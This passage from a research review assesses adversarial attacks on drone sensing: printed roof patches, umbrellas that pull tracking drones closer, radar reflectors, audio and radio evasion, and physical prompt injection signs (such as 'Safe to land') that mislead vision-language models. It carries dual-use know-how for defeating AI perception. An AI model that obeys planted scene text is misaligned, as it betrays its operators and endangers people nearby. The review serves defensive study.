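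The pattern looks more important when the effect is measured by objectness score. The random roof patch cut the average score by 29 percent and the computed one by 73 percent, so the random patch achieved 40 percent of the computed patch's reduction. The random controls also measure more than the effect of covering the car. Random strips on the ground left the car in full view but still lowered the mean average precision to 27.3, so an unfamiliar object beside a car can also disturb this detector.

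Digital controls also give a rough idea of what a plain sheet might have done in the outdoor trial. In Du and colleagues' street pictures, a random roof patch cut the objectness score by 29 percent, leaving a ratio of about 0.71. The outdoor ratios for roof patches in the street were far lower, at 0.20 to 0.34, so the computed pattern probably did work there. In the car park pictures, a random patch cut the score by 51 percent, leaving a ratio of about 0.49. The outdoor ratios for the grey car (0.51) and the white car (0.75) were no lower, so only the blue car's result suggests that the pattern itself had any effect at 60 metres.

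Random patches may hide trucks from a detector more easily than cars. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas pasted patches into images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. The small version of YOLOv5 scored 46 for trucks without a patch, 14 with a random patch and 3 with a computed one, so the random patch caused about three quarters of the fall. For cars the scores were 87, 70 and 27, and the random patch caused little more than a quarter of the fall. The paper reports transfer success rates of up to 78 percent against other model architectures. Part of that success probably comes from covering the target, since random patches also lowered the scores.

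A different team, Shrestha and colleagues, reported a control beside each attack rate in the 2026 study of roof decals discussed in the previous section. They tested the decals under thirteen conditions, using eleven models, one of them with three wordings of the request. The computed decals hid 2.9 to 6.8 percent of the vehicles from the four ordinary detectors, while an ordinary printed design of the same size hid 1.1 to 4.9 percent. The control therefore accounts for between a third and nine tenths of the apparent success, leaving a gap of at most 2.6 percentage points. With the detector FCOS, for example, one decal hid 5.3 percent of the vehicles and the control hid 4.9 percent.

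The choice of control can change how much of an attack's success is attributed to its computed pattern. SegFormer-B0 is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image. An attack on it counts as a success if the area labelled as vehicle no longer matches the real vehicle well enough. One computed decal succeeded in 12.7 percent of cases and the ordinary design in 0.1 percent. A plain grey square of the same size, which requires no computation, succeeded in 8.2 percent, about two thirds of the computed decal's rate.

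### What reaches the camera

Patterns lose some colour when printed, but this did not consistently weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues computed one set of decals with an evenly spaced range of screen colours and another with only the colours they had measured from their printer. The printer's colours made the attack stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation models, but weaker on the open-vocabulary model and two of the four detectors. Which colours were used mattered more than how many. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, and similar lightness and vividness, gave success rates between 3.5 and 13.6 percent on the same model.

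Loss of detail is harder for an attacker to avoid. In the earlier example of a 2-metre decal, each pixel of the simulated camera covers 0.056 metres of ground, as it would from 40 metres directly overhead. The decal is therefore 2 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 36 pixels across. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark stripe, so it can record at most 18 such pairs across the decal, although the digital file could hold 128.

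Each pixel covers a width of ground proportional to the camera's height, so doubling the height halves the decal's width in pixels and quarters its area. The table lists the decal's width in pixels, calculated from the simulated camera's lens, and the attack success rate against SegFormer-B0 in nearly vertical views.

| Height | Width of a 2 m decal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75 to 47 pixels | 69.1% |
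| 30–40 m | 47 to 36 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 36 to 28 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 28 to 23 pixels | 3.6% |

Each row is based on 55 to 68 views of only three vehicles, and the attacker had the model's weights. The ordinary design had almost no effect at any height, so the decline is due to the computed pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues consider this decline consistent with the loss of fine detail. That can't fully explain it, because their program had already removed detail that a camera at 40 metres could not record, and most of the decline happens below that height. The decal's size in the image probably also matters, as it did for RAND's patches.

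Slanting views weakened the decal as well. Its success rate fell from 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to 4.0 percent at 40 to 50 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. The program had used only views within 8 degrees of vertical, so a decal computed for slanting views might do better. Still, a flat roof takes up few pixels when seen from a shallow angle, which is how small attack drones often approach.

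An attacker can compensate for a higher camera by printing a larger pattern. With the same camera, a 2-metre-wide decal that fills 36 pixels from 40 metres would have to be 20 metres wide to fill them from 400 metres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an opponent might need patches the size of football fields against distant surveillance aircraft, which would suit only stationary targets. A longer lens reduces the ground area per pixel, so it shows both the target and the patch more clearly.

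Coarse patterns are the natural response, and they can be stronger even in digital tests. When Woo and Lee removed the penalty on fine detail, their ground strips cut objectness by only 33 percent. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81 percent, but a very heavy one made the strips almost a single colour and lowered the reduction to 47 percent.

Large, bold patterns are easy to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted 24 patches into VisDrone photographs, where the median labelled object is only 34 pixels across, so a patch covering a quarter of its area would be about 17 pixels wide. On average, the patches lowered a vehicle detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is best at 1, from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained to find the patches themselves, scored 0.68. Larger and more opaque patches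 hid vehicles better but were also easier for the second detector to spot. Two black-and-white patches mostly escaped it, probably because they looked unlike the ten it had trained on.

### A printed test on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal at reduced size, fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above with and without it. A vehicle at a fortieth of its real size, photographed from a fortieth of the distance, fills the same number of pixels. The team therefore used the length of the model in each picture to calculate the camera height at which a real vehicle would appear the same size. For 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs, this height was within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. The detector RetinaNet, whose weights the attacker had, found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

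The decal failed all 21 times, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹. That chance drops to 5 percent at *p* = 0.133, so the team gives 13.3 percent as an upper bound. The decal's simulated success rate for nearly vertical views was 12.1 percent, which is inside the bound. The test therefore detected no transfer from screen to print, but it was too small to show that printing had weakened the decal.

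The bound may also be too tight, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent although they came from seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the bound to 35 percent. The only success came in a close-up equivalent to a height below 19 metres, where RetinaNet's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. This close-up is outside the range that the bound covers, though the direction of the change fits the simulated results. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, because the model vehicles differ from real ones in surface and lighting. They estimate that a conclusive test would need about a hundred usable pairs.

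### Why the trials disagree

| | RAND | Du and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Full-size Jeep | Three full-size cars | Two model vehicles |
| Height | Up to 120 m | 40 and 60 m | Equivalent to 12–49 m |
| Pictures used to compute the patch | Existing overhead collections | Photographs of the same places | Simulated city |
| Result of the printed test | At most a split box, up to about 30 m | Scores cut by 25–80% | No success in 21 pairs |

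Height explains part of the difference. RAND filmed mostly from two to three times as high as Du and colleagues, with a roof patch of similar size, and Du and colleagues' results weakened as the camera rose. With a roof patch in the sun, the grey car's ratio rose from 0.25 at 40 metres to 0.51 at 60, and the white car's from 0.29 to 0.75. The camera, the place and the computed pattern also differed between the studies, so height may not be the only cause.

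All three teams had the weights of a model they attacked, so access to the model is probably not the main reason their results differed. The larger difference is that Du and colleagues also had hundreds of photographs of the exact scene from the exact height, and needed each patch to work only there. Shrestha and colleagues measured how success falls when a decal must work more generally, using SegFormer-B0 and 24 views from directly above. A printable decal computed for a single picture succeeded every time, while one decal that had to serve all vehicles and heights succeeded in 42 percent of the same views.

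The trials also define success differently. Du and colleagues count any drop in the average score, even one that leaves the car above the detection threshold. The test on model vehicles counted only a lost box, and RetinaNet's confidence fell by an average of just 0.024. Du and colleagues had no size-matched control outdoors, but comparison with their digital control suggests that two of their three car park results seem to come from the sheet of paper rather than the pattern printed on it. Without that comparison, the results look moderately successful.

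A low-budget adversary could afford to make printed patches, since RAND computed its own on a single desktop computer and printed them on paper. Someone hiding a truck could also photograph the scene by flying a consumer drone over it. The weights of an enemy's detector are much harder to get. Du and colleagues ran the trial most favourable to the attacker, but they tested only the model whose weights they had, so their trial does not show whether a printed patch would work without access to the weights. RAND ran every model on every patch, including patches computed for a different model, and none worked as intended.

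### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A patch has to keep working for as long as the camera films. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, mentioned earlier, a patch that works in 99 percent of frames still leaves 0.3 detections a second at 30 frames a second, or one every 3.3 seconds. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 37 metres in that time.

If frames are independent, as the calculation assumes, the chance of staying undetected for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If instead all 30 frames within a second share the same result, the detector still succeeds in 1 percent of frames, but those frames are grouped into one second out of every hundred on average. The chance of staying undetected for ten seconds rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, and the vehicle covers roughly a kilometre between detections.

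Real footage is probably closer to the second case. Height, viewing angle and shade affect how well these patches work, and none of them changes much in a thirtieth of a second. In the test on model vehicles, RetinaNet's confidence fell by 0.15 on average at one camera position and by no more than about 0.01 at each of the other six. Repeated pictures of one parked vehicle are not separate trials either, so Shrestha and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by vehicle. RAND's figure of 3.3 seconds therefore matches the correct average number of detected frames but probably understates how long a vehicle could stay hidden.

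This helps an attacker only if the patch already works in nearly every frame, and none of the outdoor trials showed that. An approaching drone also passes first through the heights where the patch works worst. If the drone descended steeply from 60 metres towards a parked truck, and its model behaved like SegFormer-B0, the decal would fail in more than nine frames out of ten until the drone reached about 40 metres. It would work in most frames only below 30 metres. By then a tracker may already be following the truck, and the attacker would have to break the track instead of preventing the first detection.

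## Flight experiments on tracking drones and drones guided by language models

In the overhead trials, the camera was mostly 40 metres or more above the patch, and the detector's mistakes did not affect where the drone flew. A drone that follows a person usually stays within about 20 metres of the person and steers by its tracker's output, so a mistake changes the drone's path and the next image the tracker receives.

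The pattern fills more of the picture at short range. With the simulated camera from the decal example, an umbrella one metre wide would be about 18 pixels across from 40 metres, 71 from 10 metres and 357 from 2 metres. An umbrella held by the target also fills a much larger share of the area a tracker searches than of the whole frame.

### How a smaller box pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked the follow mode of camera drones, in which the drone tracks a person the user selects. Most such drones turn to keep the tracker's box in the centre of the picture, and fly forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. They do not measure their distance from the person directly.

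A person's width in the picture is inversely proportional to their distance from the drone. If an attack makes the tracker draw a box only a fraction *r* as wide as it should be, the flight software responds as if the person had moved away and flies the drone forward until the box regains its original width. A drone that started at distance *d* stops at *r* × *d*, so if *r* is 0.5, it moves from 12 metres away to 6.

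Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas, which the person opens and points at the drone. The tracker then locks onto a small part of the pattern instead of the person. With some patterns, *r* stays about the same at every distance, so the drone stops partway. To bring the drone from 12 metres to half a metre, such a pattern would have to shrink the box to a twenty-fourth of its width. With patterns that Xie and colleagues call progressive, the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches and its camera records more detail. The drone keeps flying forward because the box never returns to its original size.

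### Trials with full knowledge of the tracker

The team built a drone with an Nvidia Jetson board and a 640-by-480-pixel camera, and ran four trackers whose weights it had. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box regained its original size. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The table shows how often the drone ended up close enough for a net gun (9 metres), for an attack that projects light into its cameras (6 metres), and for a collision (0.5 metres).

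| Tracker | Pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet | Ordinary | 100% | 86% | 0% |

The last column is more informative than the 9-metre column. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven runs began at 9 metres or closer and were almost certain to pass the 9-metre threshold. In the last column, both progressive patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every run. Even so, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 percent. The runs also used the same person and place as the videos used to compute the patterns, and an operator on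 foot does not reproduce wind or the momentum of a drone in flight.

In digital tests, Xie and colleagues measured how well the patterns work on new people and in new places. Their score averages the success rate over lenient and strict definitions of success, so it is lower than the rates in the table. Progressive patterns scored 54 percent with familiar people and places, and 34 percent when both were new. An umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person, which requires no machine learning, scored 36 percent and 13 percent in the same two conditions.

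### Flights against three consumer drones

The team then flew three consumer drones whose software it had no access to, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Each drone made only ten flights, so these rates are rough. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent.

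Only one umbrella worked, but it worked on all three drones. The team had computed that umbrella's pattern against MixFormer, a transformer. This fits the earlier finding that patterns made for a transformer detector transferred better than those made for YOLO models. The pattern also looks like a standing person, so it may work partly as a small dummy. Flights with a printed photograph would test this, but Xie and colleagues report none.

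The flights included a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted to it in ten repeated tests. Another computed pattern with a similar range of brightness also failed. Covering the person or changing the brightness therefore does not explain the result, so these flights are better evidence than the overhead trials were that a printed pattern can mislead a model the attacker has no access to.

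During one flight, the DJI Mini's remote control showed that the tracking box had shrunk to a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second and descended at 2.5. In a separate demonstration, the team caught a Mini with a net gun. The Mini never came within half a metre, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it has stricter tracking checks than the two lighter drones.

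Their range tests used video from a phone instead of a flying drone. The patterns worked well up to 20 metres, the usual limit for following a person with a consumer drone, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres. In simulation, the patterns still worked with an aiming error of about 10 degrees but were much weaker at 30 degrees.

Xie and colleagues doubt that existing countermeasures would help much. Training on crafted inputs mostly protects models that name objects, as do certified defences, which guarantee a correct output if the attacker changes only a limited part of the picture. Neither method is easy to adapt to a tracker, which outputs a position. Altering the picture before the tracker processes it does little against patterns computed to survive many such changes. One defence designed for trackers cleans up each frame by repeated calculation, which is too slow for a drone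 in flight. The researchers also tested checks on whether a track is consistent over time, which are discussed with the other defences. A minimum distance enforced by a separate range sensor might still prevent collisions, though an attacker could draw the drone in to that distance.

### Signs that a model reads as instructions

Some newer drones use a vision-language model to interpret the scene or plan the flight. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) describes a small model that runs entirely on board a quadcopter and follows instructions in ordinary language. The quadcopter flew in ten real environments, including factories, parks and urban areas.

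Such a model can read text in the scene, but it can't reliably distinguish a genuine warning sign from an opponent's trick using the picture alone. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to compute a pattern, and people can read the text too.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker put a sign on the dangerous one. In the second, a drone searched for a police car, and the attacker put the name of the police force on an ordinary car. The third task was driving. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and the smaller, open-weight InternVL2.5. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures that the team had not used to develop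 the signs.

| Task | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Emergency landing | InternVL2.5 | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Finding a police car | InternVL2.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |

On the pictures used to develop the signs, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 73 percent of cases and the wrong car in 92 percent. The university's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026), gives 68.1 percent for landing and up to 95.5 percent for tracking, but neither figure matches the paper's results tables.

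All the drone tests took place in simulators. In one, the model chose where the simulated drone landed. It chose the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but chose the dangerous roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

The only physical test used a small ground robot with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o's output was to drive on in 88 percent of cases with a printed sign on the obstacle and 4 percent without one. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54 and 17 percent. The test without a sign also removed whatever had held it, and no test used a blank sign, so the rates alone don't show that the text caused the difference. GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that the text mattered. One mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as the reason it was safe to continue.

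Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the task and the model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the model beforehand. An opponent in the field would seldom know this much. The police car test also resembles a decoy more than a hijacked command, because a false police marking might fool a human observer too.

Careful choice of colours mattered more in the landing task than in the police car task. When the team kept its chosen wordings but used plain colours such as black and white, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73 to 26 percent for landing, but only from 92 to 87 percent for the police car. An ordinary adversarial patch covering 5.5 percent of the picture did worse in the landing task, raising the share of wrong choices from 0 to 10 percent. The comparison is loose because the patch was tested on a different model, LLaVA-V1.6.

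### Later tests of written signs

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the user's request. They tested ten models in a simulated city. In navigation tasks, the signs succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against seven of the models and 31 percent of the time against the most resistant. They then put signs in the path of a real ground vehicle and report success rates of 80 to 98 percent for six models. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the word the attacker wanted.

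The success rates fell with distance, from 81–99 percent at 1 metre to 50–89 percent at 3 metres and 5–36 percent at 5 metres. On rough ground, which blurred the image, they were 25–55 percent. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the attack succeeded in only 3–31 percent of cases, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes in angle.

In *Extended to Reality* (2026), researchers placed written signs in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood and photographed them. The signs misled one model in 56 percent of cases and another in 52 percent, and were least effective outdoors.

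Signs were much less effective when they contradicted an explicit order. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) told models to plan how a robot arm should put fruit in a particular basket, then showed them photographs of the table with a printed note on it. The notes succeeded in 27 percent of trials against GPT-4o, 29 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 percent against Qwen3-VL-32B. A note that read "Have a nice day!" never changed the outcome, so the content of the notes caused the errors. Notes that only labelled a place never worked. Notes that appealed to the authority of an operator or a safety rule succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials against GPT-4o and Gemini.

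Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, object that *CHAI* mostly tested whether a model misjudges a scene, not whether it abandons an order. When they tested seven models, including GPT-5, text in the scene often influenced less than 10 percent of decisions, even though the models could read it well. But models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading signs than helpful ones, so more capable models may not be safer.

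These results are compatible if a sign works best when the order leaves the model a choice. A model told to "land somewhere safe" has to look for evidence of safety, which a sign can supply, whereas "put the banana in the blue basket" already specifies the target. By that reasoning, a drone told to search an area for enemy vehicles would be easier to mislead than one told to follow a vehicle an operator has already selected. No study has tested this on a drone, and none of the models in these tests is newer than 2025.

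Hiding all text from the model before it plans reduced the success rate of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes to zero. But a drone sometimes needs to read text, for example to identify a marked ambulance or obey a warning. Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences made models ignore too many useful signs.

The drone's speed is another obstacle for the attacker. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), four leading models took between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds to choose each action for a simulated drone. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 28 to 70 metres in that time, so it would pass a sign readable only within 5 metres before the model chose its first action. As with printed patches, an attacker could make up for distance with a larger sign. The model also has more time to read a sign when the drone is landing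 or hovering.

### From consumer drones to military ones

The *FlyTrap* flights show that one printed pattern can mislead several commercial trackers whose designs are secret. That makes a similar weakness in military trackers plausible, but the drones in the experiments followed only people, and none of them were military.

Drawing a drone closer also does not help against the most common military type, the attack drone, which already flies towards its target in terminal guidance. If the tracker's bounding box shrinks to an umbrella in the target's hands, it still leads the drone to the target. To survive, the target would have to move the box well to one side, which Xie and colleagues did not attempt. Their method is suited to use against surveillance drones that keep their distance.

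Those drones often keep a much greater distance. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a 65-times zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. If a pattern halved the width of the tracker's box around the vehicle, the drone would still stop 2.4 kilometres away. To bring the drone within 9 metres, the pattern would have to make the box about 530 times too narrow. A drone with a zoom lens might also correct the box's width by zooming in instead of flying closer.

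A laser rangefinder or radar would show that the target had not moved away, provided the flight software used the reading. Larger surveillance drones can carry these sensors, but most of the small expendable drones that Steckler describes cannot. The sensing on these small drones is therefore more like a consumer drone's, but they are mainly attack drones.

Xie and colleagues chose to pull drones closer partly because an operator can reselect a lost target. A pilot with a working video link could also notice the shrunken box and take over, but would have little time to react at short range. At the speed recorded for the DJI Mini, the drone would cover the 6 metres between its starting point and the 6-metre threshold in about a second. A surveillance drone would take about seven minutes to fly from 4.8 kilometres to 2.4 at the same speed.

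## Tests on radar, sound and radio sensors, and on combining them

Printed patterns and written signs work only on cameras. To mislead a radar, a microphone or a radio receiver, an opponent has to change the echo, the sound or the signal. The models that analyse these sensors' readings are often very similar to those that analyse photographs, because software first turns the readings into pictures.

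### Reflectors in radar images

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received along its path, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. It produces greyscale pictures of the ground, even at night or through smoke. Vehicles and other man-made objects usually look bright in them.

People need special training to read these pictures, so armies have a strong reason to use models instead. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on such a model, entirely on a computer. They trained a detector on public radar images of ten types of military vehicle set in larger landscapes, then simulated a corner reflector, a cheap and portable object whose metal faces meet at right angles and send radar pulses straight back. A reflector 30 centimetres wide can have a radar cross-section, the usual measure of echo strength,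 of 500 square metres, enough to obscure objects near it.

The detector's mean average precision was 57 without reflectors and 32 with one on the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene left it at 57, so extra bright spots do not reduce precision unless they are on or near a vehicle. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors raised its score to 56. The team tested the retrained model only with centred reflectors, so the results do not show how well it works with reflectors in other positions. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several, could hide a vehicle completely, but they did not test this.

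They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide. A bright spot on radar suggests a man-made object, simple software can find it without machine learning, and it may prompt the other side to send a camera. Attracting attention is useful for a decoy, however, which is why some decoy drones carry radar lenses.

Research on these attacks has since advanced, but only in simulation. Earlier methods assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, whereas *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) computes reflector positions that work from many angles. Four simulated reflectors fooled a recognition model in 69.1 percent of cases when the attacker had the model's weights. This result is not directly comparable with RAND's, because RAND's model had to find the vehicle as well as name it. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated such an attack with real reflectors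 and a real radar. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training on crafted inputs as a particularly effective defence for radar recognition, but one that often requires a larger network and therefore more computing power.

### Disguised voices

Zhang and colleagues also tested software that identifies who is speaking in an intercepted message, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared a sophisticated attack, which adds computed static too faint for people to hear, with three crude changes to the recordings that need no machine learning.

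| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a sound recording. Lowering it by only 10 percent reduced accuracy considerably, although listeners did not notice the difference. Two of the three crude methods therefore did more damage than the sophisticated one, and they cost almost nothing.

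The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed for a different task, fooling software that transcribes speech. It can succeed every time at that task. In one example, people heard "we plan on retreating" and the software wrote "continue forward". But the attacker needs the model's weights, and the effect disappeared when the team played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer attack, which doesn't need the weights, worked in 70 to 100 percent of cases when played through a loudspeaker, but many such tests place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

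Ordinary static worked well here, whereas random noise barely affected the image models discussed earlier. The noise in those image tests was as faint as the crafted change, while RAND's static could be audible as long as the recipient could still understand the message.

The crude methods are easier to notice and counter. In a statistical comparison of the recordings, the three crude changes formed clearly separate groups, while the sophisticated attack was much harder to tell from untouched speech. To counter the crude methods, a defender could convert every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysing it, and train the model at that rate. These methods therefore suit an attacker who needs them to work only until the defender adapts.

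### Microphones that listen for drones

Ground networks often use microphones because they cost little and emit nothing that an enemy could detect. A drone also cannot easily silence itself, because its propellers make a distinctive sound whenever it is in the air (*EchoHawk*, 2026).

The hardest problem for these networks so far is distribution shift. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, used more than 300,000 nine-second recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian maker of acoustic sensors. Zvook's own model had an F1 score of 96 percent on winter recordings, some of which came from field tests. Without any attack on the model, its score fell to 69 percent on spring recordings from combat zones, and the share of small-drone recordings it missed rose from 6 to 40 percent.

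The main difficulty is background noise. Microphones at the front stand about a metre above the ground and pick up speech, music and machinery, while most of the training data came from microphones 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers. Vilhurin and colleagues mixed recorded noise into their training sounds, which cut the share of missed drones in combat zones from 55 to 23 percent in one version of their model. Adding the noise also lowered that version's score on the winter recordings from 96 to 83 percent, so a developer who tested only on those would have rejected the change. Their best model, which combines two ways of drawing the spectrogram, scored 82 percent in combat zones but missed about a quarter of the drones.

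Vilhurin and colleagues warn that an enemy could exploit such weaknesses by imitating sounds, but they did not test this. Playing false drone sounds might be more useful to the enemy than hiding the sound of a real drone. As *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) points out, drones are rare in most places, and operators tolerate very few false alarms over long quiet periods. If false alarms from imitated sounds led operators to raise the alarm threshold, the network would miss more real drones.

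The closest experiment with crafted sound concerns a drone that finds its position indoors by using microphones to pick up echoes of its rotor noise from the walls. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) simulated a loudspeaker in the room playing a repeating sound, which they computed with access to the model's weights to mislead the drone. The average position error rose from just under 5 percent of the full range of positions to 37 percent. Without an attack, the strongest white noise they tried raised it to only 15 percent, so the computed sound probably did much more than drown out the rotors.

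Shor and colleagues also found a defence. The drone slightly shifts the timing of its rotors, which shifts its own sound but not the attacker's. Software then uses the difference to work out the attacker's sound and subtract it. This brought the error below 6 percent, but it takes several seconds and assumes a steady, repeating attack. A ground network cannot use this defence because it does not control the rotors of the drones it listens for.

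### Radio receivers and cameras that look for drones

Other networks listen for the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. Software turns the signals into a spectrogram, and an ordinary object detector draws a box around each transmission. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) tried to hide one type of consumer drone from five such detectors by sending a second, crafted signal alongside the drone's own.

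They computed the signal much as others compute a patch. Their program lowered the detector's score for the chosen drone and penalised any change in its scores for other drones, so that the operator's screen would otherwise look normal. They used random shifts in time instead of the random rotations used for patches. The crafted signal had about a tenth of the power of the drone's signal.

In digital tests, the detectors' average precision for the chosen drone was 0.90 to 0.98 without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The crafted signal lowered it to between 0 and 0.08 when the attacker had the detector's weights, and to between 0.33 and 0.64 when the attacker had prepared the signal only against other architectures. Plain noise of the same power had almost no effect.

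The team then transmitted the signal in an office, with the receiver 3, 5 and 7 metres from the drones. They had computed the signal using substitute models for all five detector architectures, knowing the designs but not the weights. The detectors missed 72 to 100 percent of the chosen drone's transmissions, compared with less than 10 percent without the attack. They missed at most 18 percent of the other drones' transmissions.

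This is the strongest physical result for any sensor other than a camera, but the drones were idling on the ground, and Gazit and colleagues report no over-the-air control test with plain noise. The other drones chose their channels independently, so some of the effect could be ordinary interference on the chosen drone's channel. Distance would matter less than it does for a printed patch, because a transmitter on the drone keeps the same strength relative to the drone's own signal. But the crafted signal is weaker than the drone's own, so it would be lost in background noise first. To defend against the attack, Gazit and colleagues suggest training on crafted signals and watching for unusual transmissions.

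An opponent can also take the simpler option of sending no radio signal. A radio receiver cannot detect a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, whatever model the receiver uses. Microphones can still pick up its sound, and Vilhurin and colleagues' recordings include fibre-optic drones.

The evidence on attacks against cameras that look for drones comes from digital tests. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, first pasted ten published patches, including some by Thys and colleagues, onto pictures of drones. On detectors trained with real pictures, the three most effective patches lowered the detection rate by at most six percentage points. Covering the whole drone with a repeating pattern worked much better. The table shows the share of drones that each detector found.

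| What covered the drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Plain white | 69% | 66% | 82% |
| Random noise | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| Pattern computed against YOLOv5 | 33% | 51% | 61% |

Random noise had slightly more than half the effect of the computed pattern on each detector. An opponent could therefore get a good part of the benefit by painting on a random pattern, without any computing, at least in edited pictures. Quaranta also reports a success rate of 100 percent at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but a threshold that high discards many correct boxes even without an attack. At a threshold of 0.5, the best patterns succeeded in 53 to 66 percent of cases.

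### Software that looks for intruders

Some drones run an intrusion detector, a model that monitors flight readings and network traffic for signs of tampering. In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues tested five detectors on recordings from a small consumer drone. In some flights, an attacker had fed the drone false position data to push it off course.

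The five models caught 94 to 99.7 percent of these ordinary attacks. The team then altered the recorded data slightly to hide the attacks. They computed some of the changes on a stand-in model trained on a public dataset from a similar drone, and worked out others by sending many trial inputs to the target model and using its outputs. In the worst case for each model, the detection rate fell to between 32 and 48 percent for the three neural networks, 36 percent for a support vector machine (a simpler model that draws a single boundary between normal and suspicious data) and 9 percent for a random forest, which combines the votes of several decision trees. This forest had only five trees, each at most two levels deep, so its result is weak evidence about larger forests.

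Aboelmagd and colleagues consider attacks that query the target more realistic because they need no stand-in model, but an opponent in the field would seldom be able to query the target. Attacks that used a stand-in were also effective, lowering one neural network's detection rate from 99.6 to 35 percent. The tests changed values in recorded data, whereas an intruder would have to produce those values in a real flight. Some of them, such as the drone's speed and the length of its data packets, are hard to adjust independently. The study also did not compare the attacks with random changes of the same size.

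### What a second kind of sensor adds

A roof pattern that fools a camera does not affect radar. Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to defeat most attacks of this kind, since each attack works on only one type of sensor. How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports.

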